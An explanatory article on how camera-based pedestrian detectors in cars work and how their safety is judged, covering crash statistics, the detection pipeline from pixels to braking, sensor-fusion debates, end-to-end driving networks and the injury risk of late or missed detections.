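# Camera-based pedestrian detection in cars and how its safety is judged

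## Why carmakers want software to watch for pedestrians

A pedestrian detector is software that finds people in images from a camera on the car. It outputs the location of each person it detects, with a confidence score for each detection. Carmakers use detectors in two kinds of system. Pedestrian emergency braking, a driver-assistance function, automatically brakes the car when it is about to hit someone. An automated driving system does all the driving within stated limits, with no person watching the road. Both systems take over work that drivers did alone until recently.

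A driver has to notice a pedestrian, judge whether the person's path will cross the car's, and brake or steer in time. At 30 miles per hour a car travels about 13 metres every second, so a delay at any step leaves less room to avoid the person. The detector handles only the first step. Other software predicts paths and works the brakes, but it can't respond to a pedestrian until a sensor has detected them.

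### Deaths on foot

Traffic crashes in the United States killed 7,080 pedestrians in 2024 and injured an estimated 71,635, according to *Pedestrians* (2026), the latest full count by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety. Pedestrians made up 18% of all traffic deaths that year. Pedestrian deaths rose from 5,494 in 2015 to a peak of 7,593 in 2022 and have fallen since. Only estimates are available for 2025. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) gives 6,529 deaths, and *US pedestrian deaths fall third straight year*, from the association of state highway safety offices (GHSA), gives 6,732.

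Pedestrian deaths have been falling for longer in the European Union, from 5,285 in 2013 to 3,690 in 2023, according to a European Commission report. Most cars on the road in those years had no software to detect pedestrians, or only an early version of it, so there are other ways to reduce these deaths.

NHTSA found that 76% of American pedestrian deaths happened in the dark and 20% in daylight, with the rest at dawn or dusk. Some 84% happened in urban areas, and 73% happened away from intersections, where drivers have little reason to expect anyone. The victims' average age was 48.

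### Where drivers fail

Police reports give the broadest evidence of what drivers do wrong. In Great Britain, officers can record up to six contributing factors for each collision. *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* (2025), a government factsheet, compiles these factors for collisions that killed or seriously injured a pedestrian between 2020 and 2024. Police recorded "ineffective observation", meaning the driver did not look or looked and did not see, for 50% of the vehicles involved. They recorded aggressive, dangerous or reckless driving for 24%, going too fast for the conditions for 10%, and distraction for only 6%.

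The distraction figure is probably too low. Officers assign these factors quickly, often without much investigation, and a driver who was looking at a phone has a strong reason not to admit it. Some of those cases may be included in the 50%. Police also recorded ineffective observation for 67% of the pedestrians, so in many of these collisions the pedestrian had not noticed the car either. For 6% of vehicles, a parked or stationary vehicle had blocked the driver's view, and it would also have blocked the view of a camera behind the same windscreen.

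Alcohol is easier to measure. NHTSA estimates that 1,070 of the 6,993 fatal pedestrian crashes in 2024 (15%) involved a driver with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 grams per decilitre or more, a level at which driving is illegal in every state. In 81% of the crashes, the drivers had no alcohol in their blood. A replacement driver who never drank would remove one cause of death, but most of the deaths have some other explanation.

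Fatigue is probably not the main reason so many of the crashes happen at night, though the evidence is indirect because no roadside test measures tiredness as a blood sample measures alcohol. Warren Forensics, a consultancy that investigates accidents, cites a 1996 study by Owens and Sivak in which the gap between night and day remained after the researchers allowed for driver fatigue and drinking.

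The remaining factor is how well drivers can see. *Making Nighttime Pedestrians Safer Using Innovative Clothing Designs* cites an American study in which pedestrians were five times as likely to suffer a fatal injury at night as by day, and a lack of street lighting multiplied the night-time risk by 2.4. It also cites an Australian study in which the odds of a fatal injury were 2.9 times as high on dark streets with lights as in daytime, and 7.9 times as high on dark streets without them. Unlit streets may also carry faster traffic, so poor visibility may not explain all of the difference. Still, such a steep rise in risk as the light fades is what one would expect if drivers were not seeing people. *The Conspicuity of Pedestrians at Night* (Wood, Tyrrell and colleagues, 2009) lists alcohol, fatigue and poor conspicuity as causes of the higher risk at night, and reports that researchers believe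 poor conspicuity is the leading one.

What drivers notice also depends on what they are looking for, so more light does not fully solve the problem. *Mobile Eye Tracking During Real-World Night Driving*, a review, describes experiments in which Graf and Krebs set out objects that might plausibly appear along a road, including a small carton, a car muffler and a model pedestrian. Drivers who did not know about the objects spotted them later at night than by day, and switching from low to high beam helped these drivers only slightly.

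According to Visual Expert, a site on human factors in accidents, drivers also fail to slow down enough after dark because they do not realise how poorly they see, and even those within the speed limit often go too fast to stop within the distance their headlamps light up. Recognising objects and keeping one's bearings depend on different kinds of vision, which would explain how someone can steer comfortably down a dark road while recognising very little on it.

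### What software offers, and to whom

Detection software avoids some of the weaknesses of human drivers. It runs the same calculation on every image, whether in the first minute of a journey or the tenth hour, and alcohol and phones don't impair it. It also checks for pedestrians between junctions, where a driver may not expect them. It can react quickly too. At 30 miles per hour, braking half a second sooner after a person comes into view shortens the stopping distance by nearly seven metres. Darkness is a problem for both software and drivers, because cameras need light just as eyes do.

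Carmakers also have economic reasons to use software. Training a detector is expensive, but copying it into another car costs almost nothing, and an improvement can go out to a whole fleet. A mistake can spread the same way, and all copies of a detector share the same weaknesses, unlike human drivers. In a driverless taxi, the software also saves the company running the service the cost of a driver's wage.

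The incentive is weaker than it looks for ordinary cars. GHSA put the cost of pedestrian deaths in 2025 at nearly $94 billion, including lost productivity, medical treatment, emergency services and legal fees, but carmakers do not pay most of that. Their customers do not get the main benefit either, since pedestrian emergency braking protects people outside the car.

In 2016, twenty manufacturers with more than 99% of the US market promised to make low-speed emergency braking standard on nearly all new light vehicles, and by 2022 about 90% of new ones had some form of emergency braking. But the promise covered only collisions with the vehicle in front. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, doubted that consumer ratings would spread pedestrian braking as fast as they had spread the other kind, so its final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for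 Light Vehicles*, requires both on all new light vehicles. The rule also requires pedestrian braking to work in dark test conditions. It originally set a deadline of September 2029 for most manufacturers.

NHTSA expects the rule to save at least 362 lives a year, counting people in cars as well as people on foot. Even if all of them were pedestrians, that would be about one in twenty of the pedestrian deaths in 2024. The estimate looks modest partly because many new cars already had some form of emergency braking. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, estimates that cars with emergency braking that detects pedestrians have 25 to 27% fewer pedestrian crashes.

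### What drivers do well

Per mile, drivers are extremely good at avoiding pedestrians. NHTSA estimates that there were 1.10 traffic deaths of all kinds per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025. Combined with its estimate of 6,529 pedestrian deaths, that implies roughly one pedestrian death per 510 million miles. Software that replaces the driver has to be compared with that figure, and a detector that works nearly all the time could still do far worse.

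Part of a driver's skill is reading intent. If two people are standing at the same kerb, one chatting with her back to the road and the other leaning forward and watching a bus across the street, a driver treats them differently without thinking about it. Drivers also easily recognise people who look unlike any pedestrian they have seen before, such as someone carrying a mattress on their head or wearing a lobster costume.

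Reflective strips on the joints and limbs of clothing also help by creating a moving pattern that drivers quickly recognise as a person, as David Kidd of the IIHS explains in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*. The institute drove three cars with emergency braking towards a pedestrian dummy in various outfits and levels of street lighting. A Subaru stopped short of the dummy in every run but one, when the dummy wore reflective strips. The other two cars did worse overall. Clothing that helps drivers recognise a roadworker can apparently make the same person harder for a braking system to handle. Drivers and software fail in different situations, which is a good reason to use both.

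### Why recognition is learned

Carmakers would prefer to build a pedestrian detector the way they build most safety software, by writing down what it must do and then programming it. But a rule that describes a person as upright, with a head above two legs, fails when someone kneels to change a tyre, sits in a wheelchair, is hidden up to the waist behind a parked car, or walks under an umbrella in a long coat. Each change to the rule makes the detector mistake a few more postboxes for people and miss a few more real people.

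Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, discuss an earlier suggestion that tasks of this kind may be "inherently unspecifiable". They argue that "pedestrian" is a human category, and that there is evidence that rules capture such categories only partly and examples must supply the rest. Developers therefore use learned perception. They collect images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and a training procedure adjusts the software until its output agrees with the marks. The resulting rules are not written by anyone, and they are hard to read in the neural networks now used for this task.

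This conflicts with the normal way of checking a car's software. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, assumes that developers specify completely what each component must do. They start from hazards, derive safety requirements, refine these into a design and then into code, and verify each step against the one before. An assessor can then trace any line of code back to the harm it is supposed to prevent.

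The top-level requirement for a learned detector is easy enough to write: identify pedestrians, so that the car can avoid them. But a set of example images takes the place of the detailed specification. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains that these images can't replace a specification, because a specification covers every possible input, including those nobody has thought of, not just a set of examples. Success on the training images also proves little, because training adjusts the software until it gets them right.

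Salay and colleagues also point out that a trained model nearly always has some error rate, so engineers must assume that it will sometimes fail, and the rate they measure in testing is only a statistical estimate. They add that dangerous situations are rare, so even a training set that represents ordinary driving well may contain too few of them. Retraining on slightly different images can change the model's internal structure, so parts of an earlier safety assessment may no longer apply. Some of the standard's techniques are meaningless for a trained network. For example, the rule against using one variable name for several purposes can't be applied, because a network has nothing that corresponds to a variable name.

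They accept that carmakers may have to use learned perception to detect pedestrians. They recommend relaxing the demand for a complete specification and keeping partial ones where possible. For instance, if no pedestrian is more than nine feet tall, the car can discard any taller detection. They also doubt that better training data alone will reduce errors enough where the risk is high, and want the design to tolerate failures. For example, the car could run two separately trained detectors and treat disagreement between them as a warning.

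### Backing up a driver and replacing one

A detector can miss a person who is present (a false negative) or raise a false alarm by reporting a person who isn't there (a false positive). Developers can reduce misses by lowering the confidence threshold, the score above which the car acts on a detection, but this increases false alarms. A miss matters much more when no one else is watching the road.

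Automatic emergency braking assumes that a driver is watching the road. In the systems that NHTSA requires, the car first warns the driver of an imminent collision, then brakes if the driver has not, or adds force if the driver is braking too gently. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the driver can still react, as in a car without the system. But a false alarm adds a danger, because the car may brake hard for no reason with another vehicle close behind. That is why NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2023), the proposal that preceded the final rule, included two tests for false activation, one of them using a steel trench plate. A designer who can count on the driver has good reason to set the detection threshold fairly high and accept some extra misses.

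Designers may not be able to rely on the driver to catch what the system misses. Salay and colleagues warn that drivers grow complacent when they overestimate an assistance system, and that long reliance on automation can erode the skill they need when it fails. This can cause harm even if nothing in the car malfunctions, because a driver who expects the car to brake for pedestrians may stop looking and fail to react when it misses one.

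An automated driving system has no driver to brake when its detector misses a pedestrian, so it depends on another sensor picking the person up or on the detector succeeding a few images later, with less road left to stop. NHTSA notes that emergency braking systems already rely mainly on cameras and radar, and that some newer ones add thermal sensors or lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

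## How a camera image becomes a decision to brake

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 miles per hour when a woman 1.6 metres tall steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead. The car will reach her in three seconds. In that time the software has to find her in the camera's images, estimate where she is and where she is going, and brake if necessary. Many systems do this in a series of steps, each using mainly the output of the previous one.

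### From pixels to boxes

An image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has about two million pixels, each stored as three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue light. If the camera's field of view is just under 90 degrees, the woman is about 40 pixels tall at this distance and fills less than one part in 3,000 of the picture. At 80 metres she would be only 20 pixels tall. In the dark, her pixels may barely differ from the road behind her. Low sun can turn part of the image white and dirt can cover part of the lens, and if either hides her completely, no later processing step can recover her from that image.

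A neural network passes these numbers through many layers of small filters and outputs boxes around possible objects. Early filters respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into larger patterns, such as a head above shoulders. YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a well-established detection algorithm, divides the image into a grid of cells. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues explain in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) that, for each cell, the network predicts boxes that might contain an object, with a confidence score for each box and a category such as pedestrian or car. Versions with more layers are more accurate but slower.

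Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*, an overview from a German research organisation, describes the confidence score as a measure of how likely the category is to be correct. But neural networks are often overconfident, so boxes with a score of 0.9 may contain a person much less than 90% of the time. Developers have to check the scores against labelled images before treating them as probabilities.

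The network can fail by giving a real person a low score or no box, or by giving a postbox a high score. It can also put the box in slightly the wrong place. A box that cuts off the woman's feet still counts as finding her, but it can make the later estimate of her distance less accurate.

### Removing duplicate boxes

Neighbouring cells often respond to the same person, so the network may output several boxes for the woman. The next step, non-maximum suppression, reduces them to one. The software keeps the box with the highest score and deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount. It then repeats the process with the next highest-scoring box that remains. The usual measure of overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

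This works well until people stand close together. Suppose a friend is walking beside the woman, and his box is the same size as hers (16 pixels wide) but six pixels further right. The boxes share a strip 10 pixels wide and together cover 22, so the overlap is 10/22, or 0.45. If the limit is 0.3, the software deletes the box around one of two real people. Raising the limit to 0.5 keeps both boxes, but also keeps more duplicates elsewhere in the image.

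*NMS by Representative Region* (2020) describes this dilemma in crowds, where a low overlap limit loses people and a high one adds false alarms. According to *NOH-NMS* (2020), no single limit works everywhere because the density of people varies so much between streets, and even within one image. The first paper proposes comparing only the visible parts of people, and the second proposes having the network predict whether someone else is nearby before it deletes a box.

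The choice of limit can greatly affect a detector's score. *Coordinate Frame Recovery, Per Class NMS and Null Return Modelling* (2026) reports tests on a detector for roadside lidar. Raising the limit for pedestrians from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the detector's overall score from 0.075 to 0.430, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Switching the step off cut the score to 0.038. A camera detector would give different numbers, but the same rule can also remove its detections of real people.

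### Setting the confidence threshold

The software then discards every box whose score is below the confidence threshold. The table shows ten hypothetical boxes, six with a person inside and four without, and what happens to them at three thresholds.

| What the box contains | Score | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman crossing in daylight | 0.97 | found | found | found |
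| Man at a bus stop | 0.91 | found | found | found |
| Child beside a parked car | 0.74 | found | found | found |
| Postbox | 0.66 | discarded | false alarm | false alarm |
| Man pushing a bicycle | 0.58 | miss | found | found |
| Poster of a footballer | 0.52 | discarded | false alarm | false alarm |
| Mechanic kneeling by a wheel | 0.37 | miss | miss | found |
| Bin bag | 0.31 | discarded | discarded | false alarm |
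| Man in a dark coat on an unlit road | 0.22 | miss | miss | found |
| Tree trunk | 0.15 | discarded | discarded | discarded |
| Total | | 3 misses, 0 false alarms | 2 misses, 2 false alarms | 0 misses, 3 false alarms |

Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.2 finds all six people but adds three false alarms. No threshold gets every box right, because the postbox scores higher than three of the people. Fixing that takes a better detector, or more information from other images or sensors. Changing the threshold also can't help detect a person if the network never drew a box around them.

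A false alarm at this step doesn't always make the car brake. The poster is beside the road and stays there, so later software can ignore it. A designer who trusts the later steps can therefore set a lower threshold. Some actions also need less certainty than others, so a car could ease off the accelerator for a box that scores 0.3 and brake hard only for a higher score.

### Following a person across images

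A single image shows where a pedestrian is but not where they are heading, so tracking software follows each person from one image to the next. It uses the boxes that the detector draws around people. For each person, it predicts where the box should be in the new image, looks for a new box close to that position, and updates the person's path. If it finds no match, it usually keeps the track going for a few images in case the detector has missed the person briefly.

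Tracking also filters out false alarms that appear in only one image, because it confirms a track only after several detections. At ten images a second, waiting for a third detection delays confirmation by at least 0.2 seconds, during which the car travels nearly three metres.

When a detector misses a pedestrian in one image, it is more likely to miss the same person in the next, because whatever hid the person, such as a dark coat, will probably still hide them. If misses were independent, a detector that missed people in 10% of images would miss the same person five times in a row in only one of every 100,000 runs of five images. Because they aren't independent, engineers need to know how misses cluster as well as how many there are. The requirements for SMIRK, a simulated braking system that Borg and colleagues built, therefore limit misses within runs of five images.

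Tracking can also fail. The software can mix up two people whose paths cross and assign each the other's speed. If someone is hidden behind a van for too long, the software may drop the track and have to start again when the person reappears, often closer to the car.

### Distance, time to collision and the brakes

The system now needs the woman's distance, which an ordinary camera doesn't measure. Software can estimate it from her apparent size. With this camera, a person's height in pixels is about 1,000 times their real height divided by their distance, so someone 1.6 metres tall who takes up 40 pixels is 40 metres away. But a child 1.2 metres tall takes up the same 40 pixels at 30 metres. Software that uses the adult's height for the calculation would place the child ten metres too far away.

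Another method estimates distance from the point where the person's feet meet the road, which appears lower in the image as the person gets closer. Hills make this estimate less accurate, and a parked car can hide the feet. Some systems compare the views from two cameras, or use a network trained to estimate the distance of every pixel.

The system estimates speed from the change in distance between images, which magnifies errors in distance. If the measured change over a tenth of a second is one metre too large, the speed estimate is 10 metres per second too high, an error equal to three-quarters of the car's own speed. Averaging over more images reduces the error but adds delay.

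Time to collision is the distance divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Here that is 40 metres divided by 13.4 metres per second, or three seconds. The software also has to predict whether the woman will be in the car's path by then. Suppose the path lies between two and four metres from the kerb. If she walks at 1.4 metres per second, she will be 4.2 metres out when the car arrives and will have just cleared it. At 1.2 metres per second she will be 3.6 metres out, directly in front of the car. A small error in the estimate of her speed can therefore change whether the system brakes, and she may also stop or turn back.

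The last step turns these estimates into a brake command. Full braking on a dry road slows a car by about 8 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice that figure, or about 11 metres from 30 miles per hour. The brakes must therefore be fully on about 0.8 seconds before the car would otherwise reach the pedestrian. From 60 miles per hour, the car needs 45 metres and 1.7 seconds, and more of both on a wet road.

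Emergency braking systems tend to wait until late in this window because the driver may brake, the pedestrian may stop, and earlier estimates are worse. An automated driving system has no driver to wait for and can slow gently as soon as someone looks likely to cross. Computing speed is seldom the main limit, since collecting enough images to be sure of a person takes far longer than processing them. The chip in Waymo's driverless taxis lets them make decisions "within milliseconds", according to Semafor's *Waymo builds custom chip for robotaxi fleet* (2026).

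### How the network learns

Training sets the millions of internal numbers, or weights, that determine a network's behaviour. The network processes images in which people have labelled each pedestrian with a box, and a formula called the loss function turns the differences between its output and the labels into a penalty. In *SAMFusion* (Palladin, Dietze and colleagues, 2025), the software first pairs each label with a predicted box, then adds up penalties for a wrong category, wrong box coordinates and poor overlap with the label. The training procedure calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the total penalty, adjusts every weight slightly to lower it, and repeats this many times.

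A common penalty for the score is its negative logarithm. If a box contains a person, a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11, a score of 0.5 gives 0.69 and a score of 0.1 gives 2.30, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties.

The loss function is also why networks learn rare cases badly. Suppose a training set has 100,000 people, 50 of whom use wheelchairs, and a network gives those 50 a score of 0.1 and everyone else 0.9. Perfect scores for all the wheelchair users would lower the total penalty by 115. Raising everyone else's score from 0.90 to 0.91 would lower it by about 1,100, so training rewards a tiny improvement on ordinary pedestrians nearly ten times as much as solving the rare case entirely.

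Developers can give rare examples more weight in the loss, but the network may then memorise those 50 people instead of learning what wheelchair users have in common. Collecting more examples works better, if developers know what to look for. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes automated systems that search the company's driving records for situations its cars handled poorly, label the data and retrain the models. Synthetic images can also fill some gaps, but Fraunhofer points out that no training set can cover everything that happens on a road.

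Labels contain errors, especially in images taken at night. If the person drawing the boxes can't see a pedestrian in a dark image, the pedestrian gets no label, and training then penalises the network for finding them. *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* (2026) uses thermal cameras, which detect body heat, to label people in ordinary low-light images. The car would need only an ordinary camera.

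### From hand-designed features to deep networks

Earlier detectors learned much less from examples. In 2005 Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs published *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection*, which described a method that became standard for years. Their program slid a window of 64 by 128 pixels across the image at several scales. It divided each window into small cells and recorded how strongly the edges in each cell ran in each direction. A simple classifier, trained on examples, then used a weighted sum of the resulting 3,780 numbers to decide whether the window contained a person.

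The program learned the weights in that sum from training, but Dalal and Triggs had chosen by hand what it measured. Edge directions work well for describing an upright person with a clear outline, but much less well for someone crouching or half hidden. After a deep network won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, researchers switched to networks that also learn what to measure. Early versions examined about 2,000 regions of an image one at a time, which was too slow for a moving car. YOLO, which Joseph Redmon and colleagues released in 2016, processed the whole image in one pass.

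### Cameras alone or with other sensors

Carmakers disagree about whether cameras are enough. Tesla relies on them alone, while Waymo and most other manufacturers combine several kinds of sensor, as Weißenberg (2026) reports in *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion*. Lidar measures distance directly, and radar measures both distance and speed.

Supporters of cameras point out that people drive with their eyes. Cameras are also cheap, which matters more in a family car than in a taxi that earns money all day. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called lidar "expensive and unnecessary" in 2019, according to Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* (2026). Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021. Musk defended that decision in messages to the editor of the news site Electrek, saying cameras had become so good that radar added more noise than information. He conceded that cameras with high-resolution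 radar would be better still, but said no such radar existed at the time. It is now widely available, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026).

Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, accepts that cameras can roughly match human drivers and calls them a reasonable choice for driver assistance. But Waymo thinks cars with no driver should be far safer than people, and Dolgov argues that their safety stops improving too early with weak sensors. One of his examples is a Phoenix dust storm in which lidar could identify a pedestrian when the cameras could barely see anything. Waymo also told Axios that visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with any of them missing. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) gives no figures for this claim, and notes that the safety standards Waymo wants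 would favour Waymo.

Results from published experiments are more mixed. The clearest result for pedestrians comes from Palladin and colleagues, whose system combines a colour camera, lidar, radar and a gated camera. A gated camera lights the scene with infrared pulses and records only light that returns from a chosen range of distances, which cuts out much of the glare from fog. The system was tested on average precision, a score out of 100 that falls with both misses and false alarms. For pedestrians 50 to 80 metres away, it beat the next best method by 17.2 points in dense fog and 15.6 in heavy snow. This is strong evidence that extra sensors can help in bad weather, although the new way of combining them also contributed to the gain.

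Radar alone is a poor substitute for a camera. *RADE-Net* (2026) found that radar held up well in bad weather but detected pedestrians poorly. Human bodies reflect radio waves weakly, larger objects can mask them, and the training data contained few pedestrians. How engineers connect radar to the camera also matters. *CLOCs-R* (2026) reviews systems that attach radar measurements to objects the camera has found. These systems estimated speed much better but found hardly any more objects, because radar used this way can't recover a person the camera missed.

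Lidar also has limits. The survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) rates both cameras and lidar "poor" in heavy rain, fog, snow or dust, and radar "very good". These ratings describe typical conditions and Waymo's dust storm is a single example, so both can be right even though they seem to conflict. *DinoRADE* (2026) likewise reports that systems using only cameras and lidar got much worse in bad weather, while those combining radar with a camera remained robust.

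Musk's point about noise has some support. In *RAF*, Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) added a camera to systems that already had lidar and radar. The camera helped in good weather, but in bad weather it helped little or even made results worse, because snow or rain on the lens produced misleading information. They then trained the system to estimate how reliable each part of the image was and to give less weight to the unreliable parts, which raised accuracy by up to 7.4 points over lidar and radar alone. The experiments tested the detection of cars, and the harmful sensor was the camera. The results suggest that adding a sensor can reduce accuracy if its data are combined poorly with the rest, and that better software can prevent much of that loss.

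Thermal cameras are appealing at night because a warm person stands out from a cold road. *Strip-Fusion* (2026) notes that thermal images make pedestrian shapes easier to see in the dark, while ordinary images give clearer detail by day. A carmaker that uses both has to buy and calibrate two cameras, and their images often don't line up because their fields of view differ.

The most serious evidence against relying on cameras alone comes from crashes. NHTSA is investigating nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system, was operating in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) raises the concern that the system fails to notice when glare or airborne dust has degraded its cameras, or warns the driver too late. In other crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, the system lost track of a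 vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla says a newer way of processing camera data eliminates the effects of glare. In July 2026 NHTSA asked for the background to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", whose contents are not public.

The investigation has no comparison group of similar cars with radar, so it can't establish how many of these crashes another sensor would have prevented. But the experiments also show that cameras perform poorly in glare, fog and dust. The case for a second kind of sensor is strongest for cars without a driver, and weaker for emergency braking in a car whose driver is watching the road. However, Weißenberg reports that cars of both kinds still can't reliably recognise unusual scenes, and even a perfect measurement of the distance to a strange object doesn't identify it.

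### Networks with no separate pedestrian detector

Some companies are now replacing the whole chain with a single network. Axios reports that Tesla, the British company Wayve and the Canadian company Waabi are developing these end-to-end networks, which take in raw sensor data and output driving commands. Tesla's network receives camera images, the car's speed, sound, maps and navigation data, according to an October 2025 post by Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, reproduced by Futu. Waymo has not gone as far. It began with many specialised models, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for recognising when a traffic light turned green, and has moved to fewer, larger ones.

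In the separate chain, reducing a person to a box discards information. Two people at a kerb both become rectangles with a position and a speed, even if a driver could tell from their posture which one was about to cross. Engineers can add outputs for posture or gaze, but they have to decide in advance what will matter. In a post that qwagrox quotes in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, Elluswamy argues that the boundaries between perception, prediction and planning are poorly defined. In an end-to-end network, a driving error during training can change the weights at every stage, including the first filters that process the image. The network can then learn which details of a person's behaviour are useful for driving. Elluswamy adds that human values are easier to learn from data than to write as rules.

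Waymo says it tried purely end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. Its main objection is that engineers struggle to see how such a network reaches a decision. Waymo therefore runs a separate system in the car that checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block unsafe ones. This check catches only dangers that its own sensors and software recognise, so it still depends on the car detecting the pedestrian.

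An end-to-end network makes it harder for engineers to find out why a car failed to brake. If a woman steps off the kerb and the car doesn't brake, the network may not have detected her, or it may have wrongly predicted that she would wait. Without boxes or scores, engineers have no pedestrian threshold to adjust and no simple way to count missed detections, which complicates any safety case. They can train the network to output boxes as well, but its driving commands don't have to depend on them, so it could box a pedestrian correctly and still fail to brake.

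## Working out what a missed, late or false detection costs

A car that brakes for a pedestrian first travels some distance at full speed, while the software confirms the person and the brakes build up pressure. Only then does it slow down. If v is the car's speed, t the delay and a the rate at which the brakes slow it, the stopping distance is:

vt + v²/2a

At 50 km/h (31 mph), v is 13.9 metres per second. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², typical of a dry road, the car covers 6.9 metres before it starts to slow and another 12.1 metres while braking, for a total of about 19 metres.

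### Half a second late

Suppose a person steps out 19 metres ahead, and the detector takes half a second longer than usual to find them. The car travels another 6.9 metres without slowing, which leaves 5.1 metres for braking. Its speed at impact is √(v² − 2ad), where v is its speed before braking, a is its deceleration and d is the distance over which it brakes. That comes to 10.5 metres per second, or 38 km/h.

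The result is so high because a braking car loses most of its speed towards the end of its braking distance. Halfway through that distance, it is still travelling at 71% of its original speed, and a car that would need one more metre to stop hits the pedestrian at 14 km/h. If the detector is 0.87 seconds late in this example, the car doesn't brake at all before the impact.

The table repeats the calculation for other conditions, always with the person 19 metres away. It assumes braking at 5 m/s² on a wet road and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds for an alert driver.

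| Who brakes, and where | Stopping distance | Impact speed, no extra delay | Impact speed, half a second late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, dry road, 50 km/h | 19 m | no impact | 38 km/h |
| Software, wet road, 50 km/h | 26 m | 31 km/h | 43 km/h |
| Software, dry road, 60 km/h | 26 m | 37 km/h | 56 km/h |
| Software, dry road, 80 km/h | 42 m | 69 km/h | 80 km/h |
| Driver, dry road, 50 km/h | 33 m | 50 km/h | 50 km/h |
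| Driver, wet road, 50 km/h | 40 m | 50 km/h | 50 km/h |

In this example, driving at 60 km/h instead of 50 does about as much damage as the late detection. The human driver reaches the person before braking. Comparing the driver with the software favours the software, though, because a driver who noticed the person waiting at the kerb might already have slowed down.

### From impact speed to risk of death

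Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, fitted curves to 202 American crashes in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup hit someone aged 16 or over. The average risk of death was 10% at 50 km/h, 25% at 59 km/h, 50% at 68 km/h and 90% at 86 km/h. For a vehicle of average height and an average mix of men and women, their formula is:

risk of death = 1/(1 + e^−z), where z = −3.28 + 0.123 × (speed − 42.8) + 0.030 × (age − 42.4)

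Speed is in km/h and age in years. The table gives the results for three ages. The published coefficients are rounded, so they produce slightly lower risks than the curve does at some speeds.

| Impact speed | Aged 30 | Aged 50 | Aged 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| 38 km/h | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| 50 km/h | 6% | 10% | 22% |
| 80 km/h | 72% | 82% | 92% |

For the 80-year-old, a detection half a second late means a 6% risk of death, and a complete miss at 50 km/h means a 22% risk. Survivors may still be badly hurt. The average risk of serious injury or death is about 30% at 38 km/h and 10% at 24 km/h, which is roughly the contact speed that carmakers asked NHTSA to allow in its braking tests.

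Late braking helps most at high speed, provided the detector's range is long enough. If a car travelling at 80 km/h detects a person half a second late from 42 metres away, it hits them at 48 km/h, and the average risk of death falls from about 80% to 7%. Real systems don't seem to achieve this. Monfort and Mueller cite research that found pedestrian emergency braking ineffective on roads with speed limits of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more.

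These percentages are much less certain than the stopping distances. About three-quarters of the crashes happened in Michigan, and investigators had to estimate many of the impact speeds afterwards. The best estimate is that an extra 10 km/h multiplies the odds of death by 3.4, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.4 to 6.2. Age had a statistically significant effect on serious injuries, but its effect on deaths fell just short of significance.

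Other data give different curves. *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death* (Tefft, 2013) used American crashes from 1994 to 1998 and found a 10% risk of death at 39 km/h. On that curve, the late detection carries an average risk of nearly 10%, about five times the newer estimate. Monfort and Mueller suggest that Tefft's sample contained more pickups and large vans. Tefft also found a stronger effect of age: a 70-year-old faced the same risk as a 30-year-old hit 19 km/h faster, compared with about 10 km/h faster in the newer formula. *Pedestrian fatality and impact speed squared* used French national data and found that the risk of death rose sixfold between 30 and 50 km/h, compared with about elevenfold in the newer American formula.

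Part of the disagreement arises because police and hospitals are more likely to record a collision when someone is badly hurt, which makes impacts look more dangerous than they are. Monfort and Mueller corrected for this by weighting their cases to match national injury figures. Lubbe, Jeppsson and colleagues (2024), in *Injury risk curves to guide safe speed limits on Swedish roads*, added an estimated number of crashes without injuries to German records. Both corrections depend on estimates of crashes that nobody investigated.

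Vehicle shape also affects how much harm a late detection does. In the American sample, the front edge of the bonnet was 33 centimetres higher on the median pickup than on the median car. That difference raised a pedestrian's risk of serious injury or death from 29% to 60%.

### What needless braking does

A false alarm can leave the car behind with too little room to stop, just as a late detection does for the car that brakes late. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h makes a needless emergency stop with another car one second behind it. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard, the second car needs seven metres more than it has to stop, and it hits the first at 38 km/h.

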